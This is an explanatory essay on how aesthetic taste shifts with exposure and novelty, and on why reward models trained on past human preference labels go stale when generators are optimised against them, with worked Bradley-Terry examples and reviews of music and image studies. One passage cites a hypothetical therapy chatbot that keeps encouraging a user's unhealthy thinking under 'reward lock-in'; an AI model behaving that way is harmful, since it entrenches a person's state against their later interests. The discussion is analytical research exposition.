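# How taste changes, and what that does to AI systems trained on past preferences

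## Learned reward and the assumption that taste stands still

Taste is the pattern of what a person or a public likes in art, music, writing and design, and it changes over time. Listeners tire of a song after hearing it too often, genres that once filled theatres lose their audiences, and a cut of trousers can go out of fashion and return within one lifetime. A work's appeal therefore depends partly on when someone encounters it and what they have encountered before.

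This now matters in practice for artificial intelligence developers, who train generators (programs that produce new text, images or music) to make things people will like. They usually use a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how much people will like an output. Its predictions are then used as scores to train the generator. Fast Company Middle East describes taste, "or at least an approximation of it", as one of the next frontiers in model development, with start-ups promising to encode it and large laboratories looking at subjective fields such as writing and design. A standard reward model gives a work the same score every time, even if people have come to like it more or less.

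### From comparisons to a score

People use rating scales differently, and asking them to compare outputs tends to give more consistent results than asking them to rate each one out of ten. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they chose between two paintings (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than when they scored one at a time (0.697). Consumer products collect similar data through ordinary use. The image service Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses the customer's pick to tune its models.

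To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each work a hidden score R and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the gap between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap between scores gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

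Suppose 100 people compare two posters and 76 choose poster A. The gap in scores that fits this result is ln(76/24), or about 1.15. Scores of 1.15 and 0 fit as well as 11.15 and 10, since only the difference matters. If poster B beats a third poster, C, by the same margin, the gap between A and C is about 2.3, and the formula predicts that 91% of people would choose A over C, even though nobody compared those two.

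In practice, R is a neural network that takes in a work, usually with the request that prompted it, and outputs one number. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. This quantity is small when the chosen work scores higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. The deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the result as a proxy, with an arbitrary zero for each prompt, and adds that its behaviour away from the labelled examples is "learned rather than observed". A score for a poster unlike any in the dataset is therefore an extrapolation.

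### Training a generator on the score

The generator then produces outputs, receives the reward model's score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. Write π for the generator's distribution of outputs, π₀ for its distribution before this training, and λ for the weight of the penalty. The goal is to maximise

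average R(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the ideal solution. Each output's original probability gets multiplied by an exponential of its score, so that π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) · e^(R(x)/λ).

Suppose a generator starts out making posters in style a and style b equally often. With λ = 1, it ends up making style a 76% of the time, the same as the share of people who preferred it. With λ = 0.2, it makes style a 99.7% of the time, and style b almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that when the optimisation is strong, a small gap in scores can shift a large amount of probability, which also magnifies any error in the scores.

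The penalty limits how far the generator moves from where it began. It has no bearing on whether R still matches what people like. (Nor does it fully prevent over-optimisation, in which true quality stalls or falls as the score rises even though preferences have stayed put.)

### What the score leaves out

We can write the true appeal of a work as r(x, h, t), where x is the work, h is a person's exposure history (what they have already seen, heard or read), and t is the date. The date stands for everything else about the moment, including what other people admire, what the style has come to signify, and what has just gone out of fashion. The reward model learns only R(x), an average over the exposure histories of the people who labeled its training data and the months in which they did so.

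Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks works by their Borda count when the data has "hidden context", meaning any influence on the choices that the model can't access. The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. History and date are hidden context in this sense.

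In the poster example, suppose style a wins with 80% of people who are new to it, but with only 40% of people who have already seen hundreds of examples. If nine labellers in ten were new to it, style a wins 76% of the comparisons, as before. A year later the style is everywhere, and four people in five have seen hundreds of examples. Style a would now win 48% of comparisons, even though every label in the dataset was honest and accurate and newcomers react just as they did a year ago. The gap in scores is still 1.15, and the generator with the light penalty still makes style a 99.7% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that people like a style less after seeing it often, and that more people come to see it often. A stale reward model is one that was accurate when its data were collected but no longer matches present preferences.

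Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the most thorough account of this assumption. They replace the single reward function of standard theory with one for each state of mind a person might be in, and let that state change as the person interacts with the system. They argue that, on one reading, the common practice of learning a reward and then optimising it judges every later moment by the person's state at the start. Their example is a therapy chatbot fitted to a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them. They call this danger "reward lock-in". A system that learns a person's taste could lock it in the same way, though with milder effects.

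In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the assumption to reinforcement learning's origins in control engineering, where a given action in a given state earns a fixed return. But he writes that people's preferences "constantly drift throughout their experiences", and can shift even while a person labels a long series of examples that training treats as independent.

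Averaging also puts unusual work at a disadvantage. A pleasant, ordinary design might beat a random rival 65% of the time with everybody, while a strange one beats a random rival 90% of the time with two-fifths of people and 30% of the time with the rest. The strange design averages 54%, so it ranks lower. Halpern and colleagues call this the classic complaint against the Borda rule, which can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. If new styles tend to begin with a minority following, averaging works against them from the start.

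### First-sight ratings

Most preference data consist of first-sight ratings, judgements that a person makes after one brief encounter. Even the specialists Zhao and colleagues recruited, research experts in traditional Chinese painting who worked to a written rubric, took a median of only 21 to 28 seconds per pair. Their ratings were not strictly first-sight, because each expert had already scored every painting in an earlier phase, and each painting then appeared in about 24 different pairs. Zhao and colleagues list this leftover familiarity as a limitation of their design. The exposure history h therefore affected the ratings, but the final scores do not show its effect.

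More annotators and stricter rules do not account for changes in taste over time. *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images by predicted human preference, used 9 to 19 experts to judge each image under detailed guidelines, with an agreement threshold of 0.9. This makes the labels a more reliable record of what this group thought at the time.

A quick look also favours some qualities over others. In the essay *epistemic calibration*, the programmer Linus Lee compares preference labelling to a shop wall of televisions, all set to maximum brightness because the brightest screen looks best next to the others. Lee argues that people choose the more colourful and detailed of two images without wanting every image in the world to look like that. Labellers compare individual images, but Lee thinks the comparison that matters is between worlds full of such images. Lee presents this as one user's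 impression of image generators, not as a rigorous study. Something similar may happen with prose. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses the blogger Nostalgebraist's complaint that fiction by the language model R1 was packed with the "eyeball kick", a flashy stylistic move that impresses the reader at once.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a field study, provides some direct evidence that early and late judgements differ, though it concerns advice rather than art. Participants rated a language model's answers immediately and reflected on them again later. They often revised their ratings after acting on the answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. Someone who finds that advice failed has learned something about the advice, whereas someone who has tired of a style may have learned nothing new about any single work in it. The finding therefore supports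 the general worry about immediate ratings more than it supports any claim about boredom.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat the underlying problem as one of measurement in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure described above). They argue that labels are good measurements when annotators agree on what they are judging, hold stable attitudes towards it, and answer through an interface that does not distort their answers. Many choices between a clear and a muddled reply probably meet those conditions. But people judging unfamiliar material, which almost by definition includes work in a new style, often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and such preferences do not carry over well to other settings.

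### Correctness does not wear out

Not every score in AI training has this weakness. For mathematics and programming, developers can use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the generator's answer and gives credit if it is right. For a fixed problem, correctness depends only on x, so a proof that passes a checker today will still pass next year, after a million people have read it, though readers may find it tedious by then. Software can stop working when its surroundings change, and a badly written test can pass a wrong program, but boredom causes neither problem.

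Developers often train the same system with both kinds of reward. Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe described in Lambert's textbook, uses about a million preference pairs, then a short stage on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. In such training, the assumption of a fixed target is sound for the checkable problems but doubtful for the preferences.

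### Three kinds of change

Appeal can change because one person tires of a work or a style. Here h grows while x and t stay much the same. Psychologists call the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation, although repetition can also make people like things more. The change is specific to that person. A picture that a heavy user has tired of may still delight a newcomer, so no single number R(x) can be right for both.

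A population's taste can also change, as it does when a genre fades or a fashion reverses. How far this differs from many individuals tiring of something at once is disputed. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether language models keep up with users' evolving preferences, cites the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who in 1977 modelled tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes to accumulated experience with a good. On that view, time has no separate effect, and a reward model that took a person's history as an input would never need fresh labels. If status, imitation or events change what a style means to people, a record of past exposure will not be enough, and the model will still need fresh labels.

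Such preference drift is hard to measure because people also contradict themselves for no particular reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time, more often for the harder cases. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others looked merely erratic. Kidney allocation differs greatly from taste in pictures, but in both, a changed answer does not by itself show a changed preference.

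The system's own output can be the cause. Statisticians call the general phenomenon performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that putting a model into use changes the data it was fitted to, so it is probably no longer the best model, and retraining starts the cycle again. A generator that fills the world with one style changes everybody's h. If the style loses appeal as a result, the effect is induced wear. The poster example is a case of induced wear if the generator itself supplied the hundreds of posters.

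*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourites from a generator's output, the picks train the next generator, and users' preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average output. With no outside data, an item with a large enough head start takes over completely, and preferences settle on it. Mixing in enough reference data leads instead to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. The model assumes that preferences move towards what the generator produces. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that AI writing tools shift users' opinions and prose, which makes this assumption reasonable in some settings. But the model leaves out boredom, and users who moved away from what they had seen too often would behave quite differently.

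The first question is whether a reward model trained on past preferences goes out of date once developers optimise a generator against it, and if so, how fast and through which of these changes. The second is whether such a model can recognise good work that current taste rejects. New labels might solve the first problem without solving the second, because people who dislike a new style will rate it low, and the reward model will accurately learn their dislike.

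## Why moderate novelty pleases most, and how strong the evidence is

Developers could allow for changing taste more easily if novelty affected liking in a regular way, and psychologists have long proposed that it does. In the nineteenth century Wilhelm Wundt linked pleasure to intermediate levels of arousal. Daniel Berlyne built a theory of art on this idea in 1970 and 1971, arguing that liking rises with novelty or complexity up to a middle level and then falls. Psychologists call this the inverted-U, or the Wundt curve. Many experiments fit it, especially those on music, but a good number of them fit other explanations just as well.

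### Reward and aversion

Berlyne's central idea was arousal potential, or how strongly a stimulus excites a person. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) lists what he thought contributed to it: physical qualities such as loudness, associations with things that matter in life, and "collative" properties such as novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict. Berlyne gave the most weight to collative properties, which people detect by comparing a thing with other things or with what they expected.

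He proposed that two systems in the brain respond to arousal potential. The reward system responds to fairly weak stimuli and then levels off. The aversion system needs a stronger stimulus to set it going, but eventually outweighs the reward. Liking is the difference between the two responses, which a simple formula can imitate:

H(a) = s(a − 2) − 1.5 · s(a − 5)

Here a is arousal potential in arbitrary units, and s is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward response reaches half its full strength at a = 2 and the aversion response at a = 5. The factor of 1.5 makes aversion stronger than reward when both are at full strength. These constants are invented for illustration.

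| Arousal potential a | Reward | Aversion | Liking H(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.32 | −0.33 |

Up to about a = 3, extra stimulation adds more reward than aversion. Beyond that, it adds more aversion than reward, and above about a = 5.6 the experience is unpleasant overall.

Novelty depends on what a person has already encountered, so a is not a fixed property of the work. Suppose that when labellers judge two styles, the tamer one has a = 3 and the stranger one has a = 5. The labellers' liking is 0.55 for the tamer style and 0.20 for the stranger one, so a reward model learns to score the tamer style higher. If exposure later lowers both values of a by two, liking becomes 0.24 for the tamer style and 0.55 for the stranger one, and a model that still uses the old scores ranks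 them in the wrong order.

Marin and colleagues note that later brain research did not support the kind of arousal Berlyne's theory relied on, and that other psychologists think people prefer typical examples of a category. Researchers now mostly test the shape of the curve, regardless of what causes it.

### Surprise and uncertainty

Early experimenters measured complexity in whatever way suited their material, which made their results hard to compare. More recent work on music often uses information theory, which begins with the probability p that a listener would give to the next note. The note's information content, a measure of surprise, is

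information content = −log₂ p

A note with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a note with a probability of one eighth carries 3 bits. Entropy is the average information content over everything that might come next, and it measures how uncertain the listener is before the note arrives:

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

Suppose four notes could follow. If all are equally likely, entropy is 2 bits, and whichever note arrives carries 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy is only about 0.24 bits. The expected note then carries 0.04 bits, and each of the others would carry 6.6. A note can therefore surprise listeners much more when they feel sure what is coming than when they have no idea.

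In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019), Gold, Pearce and colleagues calculated the surprise and uncertainty of melodies with a program that learns their statistics. They trained it on 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies, and it kept learning as each test melody played. In the first study, 43 people heard 55 melodies of about half a minute each, played one note at a time on a synthetic flute, and rated how much they liked them from 1 to 7. The researchers discarded ratings of any melody a listener recognised. In the second study, 27 other people heard 12 of the melodies seven times each. In both studies, liking followed an inverted-U, rising and then falling as surprise or uncertainty increased. Liking also fell with repetition, but the inverted-U remained.

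The curve in the first study is rather lopsided. With surprise measured in standard deviations from the average melody (z), Gold and colleagues' estimates amount to

liking = constant − 0.21z − 0.09z²

which peaks at about z = −1.2. Most of the melodies therefore lay on the falling side, where listeners liked a melody less the more it surprised them. The bend also added little to the prediction. A straight line, together with allowances for differences between listeners, explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding the curve raised this to 26.3%. The second study gave a more balanced curve, with its peak near the average of the 12 melodies.

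Gold and colleagues also tested whether the effect of surprise on liking depended on uncertainty. When uncertainty was low, listeners liked melodies of low and medium surprise about equally, and liked the most surprising ones least. When uncertainty was high, they preferred the least surprising melodies to all the others. The evidence for this interaction was borderline (p = 0.06).

Vincent Cheung and colleagues found a clearer interaction in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019). They measured the surprise and uncertainty of 80,000 chords from American hit songs. Thirty-nine adults heard 30 chord progressions from the songs, without words or melody and all in the same key, and rated how pleasant the chords were (the test is described in a later paper on the same ratings, *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*,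 by Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2024). Ratings were high when listeners felt sure of what was coming and heard something else, and also when they felt unsure and heard something likely.

Four years later, Gold's group tested another 24 people with 50 of its melodies and again found that listeners most liked melodies in which one quantity was high and the other low (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*).

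Both groups found that people enjoy surprise more when they have firm expectations, but they disagree about large surprises. In Gold's first study, the most surprising melodies were liked least at either level of uncertainty, whereas Cheung's listeners enjoyed very surprising chords in predictable passages. The difference may arise because one startling chord in a hit song is easier to take in than half a minute of startling melody. "Moderate novelty" describes these results only loosely, since a pleasing moment can be very surprising or hardly surprising at all, depending on what came before it.

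How much people like a melody also depends on what else they hear in the same sitting. Albury, Bianco and colleagues (2023), in *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies*, used 24 melodies from Western repertoire and 24 plainer ones written for an experiment. One group of listeners heard only the repertoire melodies, another only the plain ones, and a third heard both mixed together. On a seven-point scale, average liking for the repertoire melodies was 4.35 when people heard them alone and 4.99 in the mixture. For the plain melodies, it was 3.93 alone and 3.35 in the mixture. The gap between the sets was therefore 1.64 in the mixture, compared with 0.42 when they were heard separately, which was too small to be statistically reliable. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the effect of the mixture as well as how much people like the melodies themselves.

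Albury and colleagues found an inverted-U relation, in which listeners most liked melodies they rated as moderately predictable, and it changed little between settings. They found no reliable relation, linear or curved, between liking and calculated information content. This is a problem for the information-theoretic account, because they used a program similar to Gold's and adapted the repertoire melodies from Gold's. They suggest that the average surprise over a whole melody may be a poor measure of how predictable it seems.

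The wording of the question can also change the curve. Marin and colleagues had 77 women without musical training rate 92 musical excerpts for beauty, pleasantness or liking, with each woman using only one scale. After the researchers allowed for familiarity, beauty ratings followed an inverted U as complexity rose. Pleasantness fell with complexity (a correlation of −0.26) and liking rose (0.29). With paintings, beauty rose with complexity, pleasantness fell slightly, and liking showed no relation. A labeller choosing the "better" of two images could be using any of these standards.

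### Fifty studies or fifteen

Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from the previous 115 years. They judged 50 compatible with a "segmented" inverted-U, five mixed and two incompatible. Gold and colleagues, however, cite the same review as finding the effect in only 15 studies.

The 50 studies include some that found only part of the curve. If liking only rose with complexity, all the music in the study may have been simpler than the level people like most, and if liking only fell, all of it may have been more complex. Gold and colleagues do not list their 15 studies, but they contrast them with studies in which people preferred simpler, more familiar or more typical music, so the 15 presumably include only studies that found both the rise and the fall.

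Chmiel and Schubert's reasoning is sound, but it makes the theory hard to test. In the formula above, a researcher who used only music between a = 0 and a = 3 would see liking rise from 0.11 to 0.55, and one who used music between a = 3 and a = 7 would see it fall to −0.33. Neither result would count against the theory. But researchers can seldom say in advance where their music lies on the scale, and without that, nearly any steady trend is compatible with the theory. In Chmiel and Schubert's *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people's preferences followed an inverted-U for unusualness and complexity but a rising straight line for familiarity, and the paper treats all three as consistent with the model or a segment of it. The 50 studies therefore show only that few results have contradicted the theory. The count of 15 is stricter but may be too low, because a study with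 a narrow range of music could not have found the whole curve even if it exists.

A wide range of material does not guarantee the curve either. *Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove* (2024) tested 40 drum patterns from pop, rock and funk, chosen to cover the range of complexity typical of those styles, and found no inverted-U in groove, the pleasurable urge to move to music. The paper notes that an earlier study by Maria Witek and colleagues, which did find the curve, used 50 patterns, 14 of which the experimenters composed. Groove may decline only when rhythms are more complex than those working drummers normally play. If so, the inverted-U could be real but explain little about how people choose among ordinary songs.

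Statistical analysis can also produce a peak that isn't there. Researchers usually fit a quadratic curve and check that its squared term is negative. But a quadratic has to be symmetrical, as the research-methods blog Data Colada explains. If liking rises steeply and then levels off, the best-fitting quadratic may turn downwards at the far end to match the steep beginning, even though liking never falls. The blog recommends finding the apparent peak and fitting a separate straight line on each side, to check that the first rises and the second falls. Gold and colleagues compared quadratic curves with single straight lines, which shows that the relation is curved but is weaker evidence that liking falls after a peak.

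Gold and colleagues' data leave it doubtful that liking rises from low to medium surprise. Listeners clearly disliked the most surprising melodies, but when uncertainty was low, they did not like medium surprise significantly more than low surprise. The researchers acknowledge that they used little very simple music. They left out things like scales and repeated single notes because they wanted real pieces.

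### Averages and individuals

Even a well-established average curve might not describe any individual. In *Liking versus Complexity* (2016), Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier showed 30 people 144 computer-generated grey images of geometric shapes. Participants saw each image for one second and rated how much they liked it, then went through the set again to rate complexity. Average liking followed an inverted-U. But when a clustering program grouped people with similar ratings, one group of 20 liked images less as complexity rose (a correlation of −0.79), and the other group of 10 liked them more (0.87). The researchers concluded that the inverted-U can be an artefact of averaging.

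Suppose half of all viewers rate simple, middling and complex images 8, 7 and 2 out of nine, and the other half rate them 2, 7 and 8. The averages are 5, 7 and 5, so the middling images score highest on average although nobody likes them best. This peak depends on the ratings changing unevenly. If the two halves had given 8, 5, 2 and 2, 5, 8, the averages would all have been 5. Straight lines always average to a straight line, so although Güçlütürk and colleagues describe their groups with two straight lines, at least one group's ratings must have followed a curve that bent downwards.

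When Gold and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each listener, it bent downwards for 31 of 43 people in the first study and 23 of 27 in the second. Many of these listeners may well have had an inverted-U, with a peak in the middle, but the counts can't settle it because a curve can bend downwards without such a peak. For example, ratings that rise from 2 to 7 to 8 give a curve that bends downwards, as do ratings that fall from 8 to 7 to 2.

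The clustering also has weaknesses. Güçlütürk and colleagues grouped people by their liking ratings and then used the groups to explain those same ratings, which makes a good fit easier to get. They chose two groups after trying only two to eight, so the procedure could not have put everyone in a single group. The sample was also small, and the images differed mainly in the number and size of their shapes.

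*Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019), a follow-up, used real music and many more people. It reanalysed 353 people's ratings of 25 fifteen-second excerpts, from country and heavy metal to avant-garde classical. Forty other listeners had judged how complex each excerpt was. Clustering again gave two groups, with 190 people tending to prefer complex music and 163 tending to prefer simple music. Unlike in the earlier study, average liking was almost flat across complexity, with no inverted-U. Because the excerpts came from so many genres, an apparent preference for complexity may partly be a preference for certain genres, such as jazz over country.

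Some people seem to prefer the middle of the range. Güçlütürk and van Lier cite a study of fractal-like images by Branka Spehar and colleagues, who found four groups of people. One liked an image more as the measured property increased, one liked it less, one preferred intermediate images, and one had no preference. People may differ partly because of experience. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* (2023) reports that the two groups like different amounts of harmonic complexity, and Gold and colleagues found that listeners with better musical perception had more sharply focused preferences.

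These possibilities have different consequences for a reward model fitted to pooled ratings. Suppose the viewers who gave 8, 7, 2 and those who gave 2, 7, 8 choose between pairs of images according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each rating point worth one point of score. Those who like simple images pick a middling one over a simple one 27% of the time, and the rest do so 99% of the time. Overall, the middling image wins 63% of comparisons against the simple one, and the same share against the complex one. The reward model therefore scores it 0.54 points above each of them. If a generator began by making all three types equally often and was trained with the light penalty from the earlier poster example (λ = 0.2), it would end up making middling images 88% of the time.

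The result is a compromise that everyone rates 7, when a personalized system could have given each of them an 8. That loss is small, but it would be larger for the viewers who gave 8, 5, 2 and 2, 5, 8. Their choices split evenly on every pair, so the reward model scores all three types the same, and its developers might conclude that complexity doesn't matter to people who care about it a lot. The pooled music ratings look more like this second case.

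More labels from the same mixture of people would not help, because the data would still not show who gave which label. A peak in the pooled score at moderate novelty also doesn't justify aiming for it, since moderate novelty may be what most people like best, or only what two groups with opposite tastes will both tolerate.

### Ease of processing

The main rival to Berlyne's account is fluency theory, which Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman set out in 2004. According to this theory, people enjoy what they can process easily. Simple, typical and familiar things are easier to process, so people should like them more, and liking should fall steadily as complexity rises. The theory does not rely on reward and aversion systems, and it offers an explanation for the mere exposure effect, since a thing becomes easier to process after we have encountered it.

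Several of the results above fit fluency quite well. Two-thirds of the people in Güçlütürk and colleagues' image study liked simpler images more, and most of Gold's first set of melodies lay on the falling side of the curve. Many of the 50 studies that Chmiel and Schubert counted as compatible with the inverted-U may be equally compatible with fluency, because a steady fall in liking fits both. But fluency does not easily explain the third of viewers who preferred complex images, the 190 listeners who preferred complex music, or Cheung's finding that an unexpected chord can please people most when they were sure a different one was coming. Gold and colleagues think such surprises please listeners by giving them something to learn.

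The clearest way to separate the theories is to test how much people like very simple things. Fluency predicts that people will like them most, while Berlyne's theory predicts indifference, as with the 0.11 at a = 0. Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, which studied 32 people and 12 budgerigars. They played rapid tone sequences in which one pattern repeated unchanged, the pattern changed after every four repetitions, or the order was random. The birds chose what to hear by landing on a perch and the people by standing on a mat, and both could always choose silence.

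The birds stayed an average of 109 seconds per visit with the changing patterns, 94 with the fixed pattern and 79 with the random tones. This favours the inverted-U, because the fixed pattern should have been the easiest to process. But the birds stayed longest, 129 seconds, with silence. The people's averages differed by less than a second, at 6.3 seconds with the changing patterns, 5.5 with the fixed one and 6.1 with the random tones. Staying to listen may also reflect curiosity more than pleasure.

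Another test would keep the work the same but make it easier to take in, for example by showing a picture more clearly. This should always increase liking on the fluency account, but on Berlyne's it should increase liking for a demanding picture and reduce it for one that is already dull. Repetition offers a similar comparison, since Berlyne's theory implies that listeners should tire of simple pieces while still growing to like difficult ones more. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) found no such difference.

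The two accounts may describe different stages of looking. Güçlütürk and colleagues discuss a model by Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr in which a quick, automatic reaction favours whatever is easy to process. If the viewer cares enough to continue, slower, more deliberate processing can produce an inverted U. In the image study, people who preferred complex images took slightly longer to say how much they liked them (1.80 seconds against 1.64), but did not take longer to judge complexity. That fits the model, though the researchers noticed the difference only after sorting people into groups. If Graf and Landwehr are right, first-sight ratings will favour easy work even among people who would come to prefer something harder. An experimenter could test this by asking the same people to rate the same pictures after one second and again after several minutes.

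## How liking changes with repetition

Ratings people give when they first see a work can't show how their liking changes when they return to it. Two well-established psychological findings about repetition seem to contradict each other. Habituation weakens people's responses to a thing as they encounter it repeatedly, but in the mere exposure effect, people like a thing more just because they have encountered it before.

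### Habituation

*Habituation revisited* (Catharine Rankin and colleagues, 2009) lists the defining features of habituation, as revised at an August 2007 meeting of researchers who study it in a wide range of species. As a stimulus repeats, the response shrinks until it levels off. It recovers at least partly after a break, but may shrink faster when the repetitions resume. Frequent repetition speeds up the decline, and some of the effects last for days or weeks. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a different one still gets a response. A new stimulus can also revive the response to the old one, which psychologists call dishabituation.

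Most of this evidence concerns reactions that a stimulus triggers, such as turning towards a light. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that rewards lose their power in the same way. In their experiments, animals worked to switch on a light, but did so less and less as the session went on. Animals can't fill up on light as they do on food, so habituation explains this better than fullness does. People seem to habituate to food too. Those who have lost interest in one food will make an effort again for another, and watching television during a meal makes people eat more, which Lloyd and colleagues count as dishabituation. They think sights and sounds that meet no bodily need lose their power faster than food and water do.

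Pictures and songs don't meet a bodily need either, so on this account people should tire of them quickly. But a response can weaken without becoming less favourable.

### Mere exposure

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure is enough by itself to make people like something more. He noted that in 126 of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "better" and "worse", the word most people preferred was the more common one. But the reason could equally be that people talk more about what they like, so he tested his proposal with experiments.

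In one experiment, 72 people saw and pronounced invented "Turkish" words, some once and others up to 25 times. Each word appeared at every frequency for different people, so the sound of particular words could not explain the result. The participants then guessed how bad or good each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. Average ratings also rose from 2.67 to 3.78 for Chinese-like characters, and from 2.79 to 3.61 for photographs of men, which people rated by how much they might like the man. Liking increased roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five raised it about as much as going from five to 25.

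Zajonc also measured changes in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at the invented words. The reaction shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still provoked a strong reaction, so the participants had not simply grown drowsy. People habituated to the same kind of material that they came to like more. He argued that new things put people on their guard, and that people relax when nothing bad happens, which allows liking to rise.

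People can also show more interest in things they like less. Zajonc cites work by a colleague, Harrison, who measured how much one group of people explored various words, characters and photographs, and how much another group liked them. The correlations were between −0.60 and −0.69, so people tended to explore more of what others liked less. Developers who use clicks or viewing time to measure liking could be measuring interest instead.

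These experiments used brief, fairly neutral material and stopped at 25 exposures. Repetition may affect liking for art differently. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) describes a 1972 study in which Zajonc and three colleagues found that liking for reproductions of artworks rose over the first five exposures and then fell steadily. When they repeated the experiment with nonsense syllables and photographs of men, liking never fell.

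How much people like something also depends on how often they see other things. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) compares older experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, liking for those characters averaged 0.77 when others appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from separate experiments, so other differences could be responsible. But when Mrkva and Van Boven varied both counts in a single experiment, relative exposure raised liking and absolute exposure made no significant difference. They conclude that people like frequent things partly because those things stand out. If so, more exposure would do little to increase liking for a style that is already everywhere, because it has few other styles to stand out from.

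### Making a hard work easier

In 1973, the psychologist Edward Walker offered a way to reconcile the two findings. He treated complexity as a property of a person's encounter with a work, so the same work can seem simpler with experience. In his model, each person has a preferred level of complexity and likes a work less the further it is from that level. *Rated preference for musical compositions as it relates to complexity and exposure* (Heyduk, 1975) tested this optimal-complexity model and treated mere exposure as a special case of it, in which repetition brings a work that was too complex closer to the level the person prefers.

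The curve H(a) illustrates the model. Here a is the complexity the listener experiences, and we assume that each hearing lowers it by 1 until it reaches zero.

| Hearing | Hard work, a | Liking | Easy work, a | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −0.33 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.11 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.11 |
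| 7 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

An experimenter who stopped after five hearings of the hard work would report a mere exposure effect, while one who used the easy work would report only boredom. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with one unit of liking equal to one point of score, they pick the easy work 71% of the time on first hearing, and a reward model trained on those choices will score it higher. By the fifth hearing, they would pick the hard work 61% of the time. Ratings from a first hearing therefore rank the two works wrongly for anyone who comes back more than twice.

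The newcomers' choice is still partly reasonable. Total liking over all eight hearings is 1.77 for the easy work and 1.57 for the hard one, which does not quite make up for its unpleasant start. A listener with an endless supply of fresh easy works could like each one at 0.55 and would have no reason to persevere with anything harder. A generator could provide that supply, unless its works are so alike that hearing one makes the others less fresh.

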